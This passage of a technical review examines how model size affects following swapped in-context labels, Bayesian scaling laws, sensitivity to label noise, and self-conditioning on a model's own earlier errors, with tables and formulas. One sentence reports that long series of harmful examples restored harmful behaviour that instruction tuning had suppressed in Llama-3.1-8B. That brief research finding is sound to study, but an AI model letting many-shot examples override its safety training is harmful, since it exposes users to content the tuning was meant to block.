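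In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) tested the LLaMA and Falcon families and found that models usually did significantly worse with swapped labels than with ordinary ones. The two studies are compatible, since a model can follow swapped labels most of the time and still do worse with them than with ordinary ones.

### When following the examples is a mistake

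Whether a model should follow swapped labels depends on why they were swapped. A company might use a scale on which 1 is the best score and 5 the worst, and give the model a few rated reviews to show this. A model that still treats 5 as excellent will rate new reviews backwards. But if someone swapped the labels by mistake, for example by mixing up two columns in a spreadsheet, a model that follows them will mislabel new reviews.

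The prompt may be identical whether the unusual labels are deliberate or mistaken, so no model could always get both cases right without more information. The ability that lets a model learn an unusual scale also lets it learn someone's mistake. Low accuracy in the swapped-label test is therefore a sign of successful learning if the labels are deliberate and of contamination if they are errors. Explaining the scale would help in the first case, and warning the model that some labels may be wrong might help in the second.

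### Weighing examples against the usual meaning

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, is one way to understand the effect of model size. In this view, the model starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives each labelling rule before seeing any examples. Each example then raises the probability of the rules that predict its label well.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turn this into a formula for the probability of the next label. With two possible rules and n examples that all follow the same one, it is

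p = (ρ₁·P₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₂·P₂^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₁·P₁^(Kn) + ρ₂·P₂^(Kn)).

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the prior probabilities of the rules, and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities each rule assigns to the kind of label shown. K measures how efficiently the model learns from examples. If K is 0.5, two examples have the effect of one full update.

Suppose a model gives the swapped rule a prior of 1% and the usual rule 99%. Each rule gives a probability of 0.9 to the label it favours and 0.1 to the other. With K = 1, every swapped example multiplies the odds of the swapped rule by 0.9/0.1 = 9:

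- Before any examples, the odds are 1 to 99.
- After one example, they are 9 to 99, or a probability of 8%.
- After two, they are 81 to 99, or 45%.
- After three, they are 729 to 99, or 88%.

The probability of a swapped label on the next review is then 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1, or about 0.80.

Model size could affect both the prior and K. A larger model probably understands better what "positive" means, which should make it harder to sway, but it may also learn more from each example. The next table gives the probability of a swapped label for two invented models that differ in both.

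| Swapped examples | Small model (prior 1%, K = 0.25) | Large model (prior 0.1%, K = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The large model starts with more confidence in the usual meaning but switches to the swapped one after fewer examples. The small model also learns the swapped rule, but it needs more than four examples, so a researcher who stopped at four would wrongly conclude that it couldn't learn the rule.

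Arora and colleagues' results on size come mostly from toy models with 1 to 16 layers, trained on artificial text from five known sources. Models with fewer than three layers did not learn from examples. Longer examples raised K, particularly in the larger models. When the researchers trained the models further on just one of the five sources, the prior moved towards that source much more slowly in larger models. These results make it plausible that both K and the prior depend on size, but they don't show how either changes in commercial models.

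The formula also fits real models. Arora and colleagues tested it on seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, from 1 to 405 billion parameters. Three formulas with no basis in Bayes' theorem fitted about equally well, so the researchers do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian. Their main experiments did not include swapped labels, but *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applied a similar model of belief updating to swapped labels on financial news. The belief model's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the language model's behaviour on data not used for fitting. The language model needed many more examples to adopt the swapped labels than to adopt a persona, as expected if swapped labels have a low prior.

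Instruction tuning may work by lowering the prior too. Arora and colleagues found that tuning made harmful behaviour less likely at first in Llama-3.1-8B, but a long enough series of harmful examples brought it back. If tuning has the same effect on labels, Flan-PaLM might have followed the swapped labels had it seen more than 16 examples of each.

### Do larger models pick up more noise?

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, offer a different explanation, which is that larger models use more features of the examples, including useless ones. They prove this for two very simplified models. In a film review, "wonderful" would be a useful feature and "just" a useless one.

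In the first, each label is a number computed as a weighted sum of the input's features, plus random noise. The model has a single layer of simplified attention, and its size is the rank r of one matrix, which limits how many independent features it can use. After training, the best model of rank r uses the r features that vary most and ignores the others. If the training prompts were long, its average squared error on a new prompt is roughly

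error ≈ U + (1/M)·[(r + 1)·S + r·U + r·σ²],

where M is the number of examples in the prompt and σ² is the variance of the noise in their labels. S is the strength of the signal in the features that the model uses, and U is the strength of the signal in those it ignores.

A larger r can reduce U by including more relevant features, but it increases the part in brackets because each extra feature also adds noise. If a small model already uses every relevant feature, U is zero, and adding eight irrelevant features raises the error by 8·(S + σ²)/M. With M = 16 examples and S = 1, the increase is 0.5 without label noise and 1.0 if σ² = 1. The increase shrinks as the number of examples grows.

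The second model labels an input by whether two hidden features agree, and its size is its number of attention heads. The best small model is part of the best large one, which has extra heads for less important features. When two of the eight features are important, the average squared noise is half as large in the small model as in the large one.

Both models suggest why a larger network might be worse at ignoring random mistakes, but neither explains the swapped-label results. In the first, reversing the sign of every label reverses the prediction at every rank. In the second, the heads come in opposite pairs, so reversing every label leaves the prediction unchanged at both sizes. Neither reproduces the difference between a small language model, which knows what "positive" usually means and keeps to it, and a larger one, which follows the swapped labels.

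Shi and colleagues also tested real Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using 16 examples per prompt. As they swapped more labels, the larger models lost more accuracy than the smaller ones, in both the base and chat versions. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' findings but fits the Bayesian explanation equally well. In a more specific test, they added an irrelevant sentence to a film review. In the final layer, Llama-2-13B attended mainly to the review, while Llama-2-70B attended to both. The theory predicts this difference, but two models and one layer are weak evidence, and a model can attend to a sentence without changing its answer.

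*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about noise. It compared 21 models with up to half of the labels swapped and found that robustness grew with capacity. Parameter count was a poor guide to robustness, since a 3-billion-parameter model with 36 layers did slightly better than a 7-billion-parameter one with 28. Models that scored below 70% with correct labels had almost no robustness.

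The share of swapped labels probably explains much of the disagreement. If 3 of 12 labels are wrong, the other 9 still support the usual rule. With the invented numbers above and K = 1, the 12 examples together multiply the odds of that rule by 9⁶, or about 530,000. A model that learns efficiently should therefore become more certain of the right rule, but if all 12 labels are wrong, it should become more certain of the wrong one. Larger models could thus be less affected than smaller ones by a few wrong labels but more affected when all the labels are swapped. Results for prompts with fewer than half of the labels swapped should be kept separate from results for fully swapped ones, because averaging them would hide this difference.

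### Newer model families

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that small models cannot override the usual meaning of labels. His main measure, the "semantic override rate", was zero in every experiment. It would be zero for any model, because it counts answers that are both correct in the usual sense and in agreement with the swapped label, and no answer can be both.

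His accuracy figures are more informative. The table shows them for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models after eight examples, first with correct labels and then with swapped labels.

| Task | 1B | 4B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 84.2% → 66.9% | 90.7% → 81.6% | 93.1% → 63.0% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 83.2% → 59.2% | 92.2% → 81.1% | 95.0% → 57.4% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 65.6% → 55.3% | 80.0% → 74.7% | 81.4% → 62.7% |
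| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 65.7% → 49.5% | 72.5% → 59.3% | 78.0% → 72.2% |
| Hate speech (ETHOS) | 73.0% → 35.9% | 69.1% → 57.3% | 75.1% → 43.1% |

The accuracy lost to swapped labels showed no steady trend with model size. The loss was smaller in the 4-billion-parameter model than in the smallest model on all five tasks, but larger in the largest model than in the 4-billion-parameter model on four of them. On three further tasks with three or four labels, Krishna Kumar rotated the labels instead of swapping them, and the loss grew at each step in size. Two of these three tasks provide little evidence about the smallest model, because its accuracy on them was not far above chance even with correct labels.

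The base version of Llama-3.1-8B followed swapped labels even though it is a fairly small model. On SST-2, its accuracy fell from 78.5% after one swapped example to 37.4% after eight, so most of its answers matched the swapped labels. Its average accuracy over the table's five tasks was 45.5%, slightly below guessing. GPT-3, which has about 20 times as many parameters, did not fall below guessing even with more examples, although the tasks were not all the same. The instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B followed the swapped labels less than the base version on four of the five tasks, which agrees with the comparison of PaLM and Flan-PaLM.

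Two other tests suggest that the task matters at least as much as size. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), even models with about 1.3 billion parameters learned swapped labels from examples. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), the model had to say whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped. It did very poorly when given examples in the prompt and much better after additional training on the examples.

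*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) reports the clearest trend in a newer model family, based on tests of four Qwen3 base models with 12 examples per prompt. In the table, a positive margin means that the model favours the label that fits the pattern in the examples.

| Measure | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, ordinary labels | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
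| Margin, swapped labels | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| Margin, meaningless labels ("foo", "bar") | 0.32 | 0.87 | 1.62 | 2.43 |
| Part due to the examples | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| Part due to the words' meaning | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |

The last two rows are calculated from the first two. With ordinary labels, the examples and the meaning of the words favor the same answer, so the margin is the sum of their effects. With swapped labels, they favor different answers, so the margin is the effect of the examples minus the effect of meaning. Half the sum of the two margins is therefore the effect of the examples, and half the difference is the effect of meaning.

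The examples and the words' usual meaning both had more influence in larger models, but the influence of the examples grew faster. The two almost cancelled out in the smallest model, while in the largest the examples outweighed the usual meaning by 1.05 in log-odds, or odds of about 2.9 to 1. The larger models therefore followed swapped labels more readily even though the usual meaning also affected them more, much like the large model in the invented Bayesian example. The change was gradual, although accuracy alone could make it look like a sudden new ability.

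Gao and Gao traced part of this to particular attention heads. Some heads, which they call readers, find examples of the same class as the new sentence and copy their labels, much as induction heads copy words. Others, called brakes, reduce the influence of the labels' usual meanings. To measure these effects, they switched heads off one at a time and added up the changes. By this measure, the brakes lowered the influence of usual meanings by 1.7 in the smallest model and 4.0 in the largest, and the readers' combined effect grew from 2.1 to 5.9.

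Instruction tuning made both parts of Qwen3-4B's margin about 2.5 times as large, raising them to 7.30 for the examples and 6.75 for meaning. The ratio of meaning to examples rose only from 0.88 to 0.92, so the tuned model still slightly favoured the swapped labels, unlike Flan-PaLM.

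## A model's own earlier errors

A language model's own mistakes stay in its context and can lead to more mistakes later. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call this effect self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Mislabelled examples can have a similar effect, but those errors come from whoever wrote the prompt.

### Early evidence from code and long answers

*A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models* (Ding, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested CodeGen, a family of code-writing models, on completing 100,000 Python functions from public projects. A program checked the completions for errors that can be detected without running the code. When the existing code used an undefined name, 26% of the 2-billion-parameter model's completions contained the same type of error, about 8 times the rate for other files. For one formatting mistake, the rate was more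 than 200 times as high when the existing code already contained it.

These errors were in human-written code, and the figures are correlations. A programmer who leaves unused variables in one function may well do so in the next, so a model can predict the rest of the file well by repeating the habit. The published figures cover only the 2-billion-parameter model, although the paper reports similar results for the other sizes.

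Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, credits Muru Zhang and colleagues with the term "hallucination snowballing". The term describes a model that gives a wrong answer early and then supports it with claims it could identify as false if asked about them separately.

### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt contains a list of 100 five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives one word, adds its number to a running total and replies with the new total. If the first word is "alarm" (88) and the second is "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and then 57.

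Even a constant error rate would eventually ruin such a task. If a model gets each turn right with probability p, its chance of completing t turns without a mistake is p^t. This falls to one half after

t = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

turns, which is about 69 turns for p = 0.99. Qwen3-32B, the best of the first seven models tested, was almost perfect on the first turn but had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would have been enough to produce that result.

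Sinha and colleagues also measured turn accuracy, which counts only whether the latest change to the total is right. A model that correctly adds 5 to a wrong total gets credit for that turn, so an old mistake doesn't count again. Turn accuracy still fell as the task went on.

This could be due to the growing length of the context or to the errors in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format and controlled how many were wrong. They then compared accuracy at turn 100, where all the histories are about equally long. Accuracy fell even when every earlier reply was correct, so length was partly responsible. It fell further as the share of wrong replies grew, so the errors also contributed.

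*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) also found that, in longer written answers, changing the correctness of the earlier text affected the correctness of what followed, and that length had a separate effect. Introducing errors reduced later correctness more than correcting errors improved it.

### What size does and doesn't solve

The running-sum experiments covered Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and three models with more than 200 billion: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. With a correct history, accuracy at turn 100 improved with size and was nearly perfect in the three largest models. Errors in the history made even those three less accurate, and more errors lowered accuracy further, so greater size did not prevent self-conditioning.

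Sinha and colleagues write in their text that size does not mitigate self-conditioning, but in a figure caption they write that size increases it. The results clearly support the first statement. Whether they support the second depends on how the drop in accuracy is measured. For example, if errors in the history lowered a small model's accuracy from 50% to 25% and a large model's from 98% to 70%, the large model would lose slightly more percentage points (28 compared with 25) but a much smaller share of its accuracy (29% compared with 50%). Its loss in log-odds would be nearly three times as large as the small model's. They plot the accuracies without estimating how the drop changes with size on any of these scales, and the three largest models come from three different developers. It is therefore still unclear whether size makes self-conditioning worse.

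Larger models might plausibly be more affected by their own earlier errors, because a long series of wrong totals is a pattern and larger models are often better at continuing patterns. But they also make fewer mistakes, so in ordinary use they have fewer errors to react to. In the experiments with natural histories, larger models completed many more turns before their first mistake.

Planted errors may also be a worse substitute for a model's own errors when the model is larger. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that instruct models are less uncertain when processing their own text than when processing another model's. The difference was absent at about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. This probably matters little for the running sum, because each reply is only a number and has little style to recognise.

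The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read failed attempts by AI agents on three benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, such as an agent repeating an unsuccessful search. An agent could also repeat a search because it can't find a better approach, so these cases don't show that the earlier failure caused the later one.

### Earlier answers that are not errors

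A model's own answer can affect the next one even when it isn't a mistake. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) tested 22 models on pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?" It set the first answer to "yes" or "no" and measured how much this changed the second. The table shows the average absolute change in the probability of "yes" for the main instruction-tuned models.

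| Family | Change in probability, from smaller to larger models |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.14 (0.5B), 0.22 (1.5B), 0.13 (3B), 0.09 (7B), 0.12 (14B), 0.07 (32B), 0.12 (72B) |
| Qwen3 | 0.71 (0.6B), 0.09 (1.7B), 0.17 (4B), 0.09 (8B), 0.08 (14B), 0.09 (32B) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.17 (8B), 0.06 (70B) |
| Gemma 2 | 0.06 (9B), 0.07 (27B) |

The smallest Qwen3 model reacted far more than any other, but there was no steady trend above 1.7 billion parameters. The probabilities may also understate the effect, because in about two thirds of the test pairs the model gave its second answer a probability of at least 99% when asked that question alone.

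The direction of the effect also varied, so models don't simply stay consistent with what they have written. In Llama-3.1-8B, answering "yes" to the first question made "yes" less likely for the second in about four fifths of the pairs. In a later version of Qwen3-4B, the second answer moved towards the first in 12% of pairs when the prompt asked the model to act as a survey respondent, and in 81% when it asked the model to act as an assistant.

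Armstrong also found that the effect involved more attention heads in larger models. The ten most important heads accounted for all of it in the three smallest instruction-tuned models, but only 28% to 40% of it in the two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. Switching off a few heads might therefore remove the effect in a small model but not in a large one.

### False claims in long answers

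Chakrabarti argues that larger models are less reliable because their false claims snowball faster. He tested 11 models from the Qwen3 (0.6 to 32 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion) and OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion) families. The models wrote long factual answers to prompts from the benchmarks FActScore (biographies), LongFact++ (a wide range of topics) and WildHallucinations (subjects people had asked chatbots about). A Claude model split the answers into individual claims and checked them against web pages. "False" here means Claude found no support for the claim.

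For each model, he fitted a curve to the share of false claims from the start of an answer to the end. His main measure is the relative rise,

relative rise = (false at the end − false at the start) / false at the start.

The table shows the results for Qwen3 on LongFact++. The final shares and percentage-point rises are calculated from the published starting rates and relative rises.

| Model | False at the start | False at the end | Relative rise | Rise in points | Rise in log-odds |
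|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63.0% | 71.8% | 13.9% | 8.8 | 0.40 |
| 1.7B | 38.3% | 56.9% | 48.5% | 18.6 | 0.75 |
| 4B | 26.5% | 49.4% | 86.6% | 22.9 | 1.00 |
| 8B | 21.2% | 41.7% | 96.6% | 20.5 | 0.98 |
| 14B | 18.7% | 34.1% | 82.1% | 15.4 | 0.81 |
| 32B | 11.1% | 28.1% | 152.8% | 17.0 | 1.14 |

The relative rise is 11 times as large in the largest model as in the smallest, but the rise in percentage points peaks at 4 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter model makes fewer false claims at the end of its answers than the 4-billion-parameter model makes on average over a whole answer. On this benchmark, the larger models are more reliable throughout their answers.

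Much of the growth in the relative rise comes from dividing by a smaller starting rate. If every claim at the end were false, the smallest model's rate could rise by only 59%, because it starts at 63%, while the largest model's could rise by about 800%. The same problem affects the paper's most dramatic figure, a 39-fold growth in the relative rise on FActScore, from 5.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 229.6% for the 32-billion-parameter one. The smaller model started with 90.1% false claims, so its rate could not have risen by more than 11%. In percentage points, the rise grew roughly sixfold, from about 5 to 32.

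The results give the claim some support when measured in log-odds, which are less sensitive to the starting rate. On LongFact++, log-odds rose more in the largest model than in the smallest in all three families, although in Qwen3 most of that difference came below 4 billion parameters. On FActScore, log-odds rose less in the largest Llama and OLMo models than in the smallest.

WildHallucinations provides the best evidence for Chakrabarti's view. The smallest Qwen3 model's rate of false claims rose from 89% to about 92%, while the largest model's rose from 45% to about 85%, so most of the large model's advantage disappeared by the end. But the sample has only 48 subjects, and the trend is uneven, since the rate rose by 37 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and by only 17 for the 14-billion-parameter model.

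The error rate may also rise over the course of an answer because the facts get harder. A biography usually begins with the best-known facts and then moves on to obscure ones. A large model knows more of the famous facts, so its error rate starts lower, but it may still not know the obscure ones near the end. This could produce a large relative rise without any self-conditioning.

### When one false claim follows another

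Chakrabarti tested more directly whether a false claim makes the next claim more likely to be false, by comparing consecutive claims in answers from the four Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. He used only answers that contained both true and false claims, which excludes subjects the model knew nothing about. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Ratio | Difference in points | Odds ratio |
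|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 | 1.4 |
| 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 | 2.3 |
| 4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 | 2.3 |
| 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 | 2.4 |

The ratio rises steadily from 1.08 to 1.71. The other two measures rise sharply between the first two models and then hardly change, so the later growth in the ratio mostly reflects larger models making false claims less often after true ones. The smallest model's ratio could not exceed 1.35, because 74% of its claims are false even after a true one.

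The steady climb also depended on how randomly the models chose tokens. On a smaller set of 32 prompts, with each model always choosing its most likely next token, the ratio was above 1 at every size but didn't increase steadily. It was 1.43, 2.05, 2.14, 1.66 and 1.79 for models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, in order of size.

False claims tend to come in groups for other reasons too. A model that knows about a scientist's discoveries but not her childhood may make several false claims in a row about it. Restricting the comparison to mixed answers reduces this problem but can't remove it, because the model's knowledge also varies within an answer.

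### Measuring risk with a larger model

To get closer to a cause, Chakrabarti compared each model with a larger one from the same family, which he calls the oracle. For a possible next token x, the disagreement between the two is

δ(x) = log p(x | model) − log p(x | oracle).

A positive value means that the model considers the token more likely than the oracle does. He then splits the average squared disagreement into two parts, weighting each token by the model's own probability:

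average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ.

The first part is the squared bias, which measures how far the two models differ on average. The second is the risk, which measures how much the disagreement varies across possible tokens. Suppose the model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the oracle gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The disagreements are −0.59 and 1.61, so the squared bias is 0.26 and the risk is 1.21. The model is equally likely to choose either token, but according to the oracle one is a safe choice and the other is a bad one.

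Between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, the risk grew from 31% to 49% of the total because, although both parts shrank with size, the bias shrank faster. The "oracle" models were also fallible. Qwen3-32B, one of the models in this role, made false claims roughly a quarter of the time on LongFact++.

The risk also lasted longer than the model's uncertainty. Both jumped at the start of an answer's first false claim, but the uncertainty fell halfway back within one token, while the risk took three to five tokens to do so. A detector that relies on the model's uncertainty could therefore miss the risk just after a false claim.

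The intervention reduces the risk without changing the average disagreement μ. Where the oracle strongly prefers a token that the model considers unlikely, it replaces the model's probabilities with

q(x) ∝ p(x | model) · exp(−λ·(δ(x) − μ)² + ν·δ(x)).

The λ term lowers a token's probability more the further its disagreement is from the average, and ν keeps that average unchanged. In six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, this lowered the share of false claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. The smallest reduction was in OLMo-3-7B, from 60.6% to 39.4%, and the largest was in Llama-3.2-3B, from 45.7% to 11.9%. In Qwen3, the reduction was 41% at 4 billion parameters, 63% at 8 billion and 60% at 14 billion.

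These reductions are good evidence that the choice of words after a disagreement affects later accuracy. Increasing the variance in the Qwen3 and OLMo models had no such benefit, so disturbing the text doesn't by itself explain the improvement. But the figures are for each model's best setting, chosen after seeing the results. The method also needs a larger model running alongside, and a user who has one could use that model instead.

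A second version changed only the words between two consecutive false claims, and Chakrabarti reports that this prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. This is much weaker evidence because he had selected cases in which the second claim was false, so generating it again in any way would probably have produced some true claims. In Qwen3-8B, the new claim was still false 61% to 67% of the time with the intervention, whereas only 50% of the model's claims that followed a false one were false in the ordinary answers above.

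### Thinking as a remedy

Thinking models did much better on the running sum. With thinking on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards thinking models for correct results, so they may be less inclined to continue a pattern. Their reasoning from earlier turns is also deleted from the context, which may help them approach each turn afresh. Gemma 3 models without this training still self-conditioned when they reasoned step by step, so writing out reasoning was not enough by itself. Because these models also kept their earlier reasoning in the context, the result fits both explanations.

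The Qwen3 models did not refer to their earlier totals in their reasoning. To find the right total without them, a model must add up all the numbers again, which is possible here because the words and numbers are still in the prompt. But this seems inconsistent with the definition of turn accuracy, because after a wrong total, moving to the true total is the wrong change and should not get credit. Either the scoring was different in this test or the models used the last total without mentioning it.

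Thinking helped much less in *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 11 thinking models problems, each with a wrong solution, and told them to check that solution before writing their own. The eight tasks included competition maths, science questions and code. The table shows average accuracy across the eight tasks, calculated from the published results, for the three model families tested at two sizes.

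| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Loss in points | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 56.0% | 24.2% | 31.8 | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.9% | 50.4% | 16.5 | 25% |
| Nemotron-7B | 59.3% | 42.0% | 17.4 | 29% |
| Nemotron-32B | 74.4% | 54.9% | 19.5 | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.3% | 29.4% | 22.9 | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.4% | 39.7% | 21.6 | 35% |

The larger model lost a smaller share of its accuracy in every family. In percentage points, the loss was clearly smaller only in GPT-OSS. Cheng and colleagues conclude that size does not substantially reduce the problem, which is fair for Nemotron and Qwen3 but not for GPT-OSS.

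Two commercial models did better on the four maths tests. One wrong draft lowered GPT-5's score by at most 6.3 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by at most 3.9. The drafts came from open models that were weaker on these tests, so the mistakes may have been easier for the commercial models to spot.

Most of these drafts were not the model's own work, but another test used a model's own answers. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually fell when it repeatedly revised its previous solution, whereas taking a majority vote among independent attempts raised accuracy.

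Cheng and colleagues also used the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, to see how a draft affects the next attempt. The models' new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written without it were. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy on most tasks. Even when GPT-OSS-20B had itself correctly rejected the draft, it did much worse than without one, while the Nemotron models recovered.

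Qwen3 models were therefore stable in the running-sum experiment but lost more than 20 points in the one by Cheng and colleagues. The instructions may explain the difference. In the running sum, a model could ignore its old answers, whereas Cheng and colleagues asked it to examine the wrong solution. Thinking may help mainly when it lets the model start again. It can also hurt performance when the model keeps returning to misleading material, as it did with some irrelevant details.

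Reliably solving a problem without an earlier error does not always protect a model either. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared accuracy on individual problems with and without an earlier wrong reply in the conversation. For GPT-4.1, the correlation between the two was only 0.13 and not significant, so accuracy without the wrong reply was a poor predictor of accuracy with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the correlation was 0.52.

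### Self-checking and removing the history

Asking Gemma 3 models to check their earlier totals in the running-sum task helped in the first turns, but the checks filled up the context, and accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from checking, often because they made new arithmetic mistakes as they did it.

Deleting old turns worked better. Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in the context of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, and the fewer turns they kept, the longer it stayed accurate. Part of the gain may come from the shorter context rather than from the missing errors. The method suits this task unusually well because the next total depends only on the last total and the new number. Deleting a programming agent's earlier turns would remove its mistakes, but also the decisions and test results it needs to continue.
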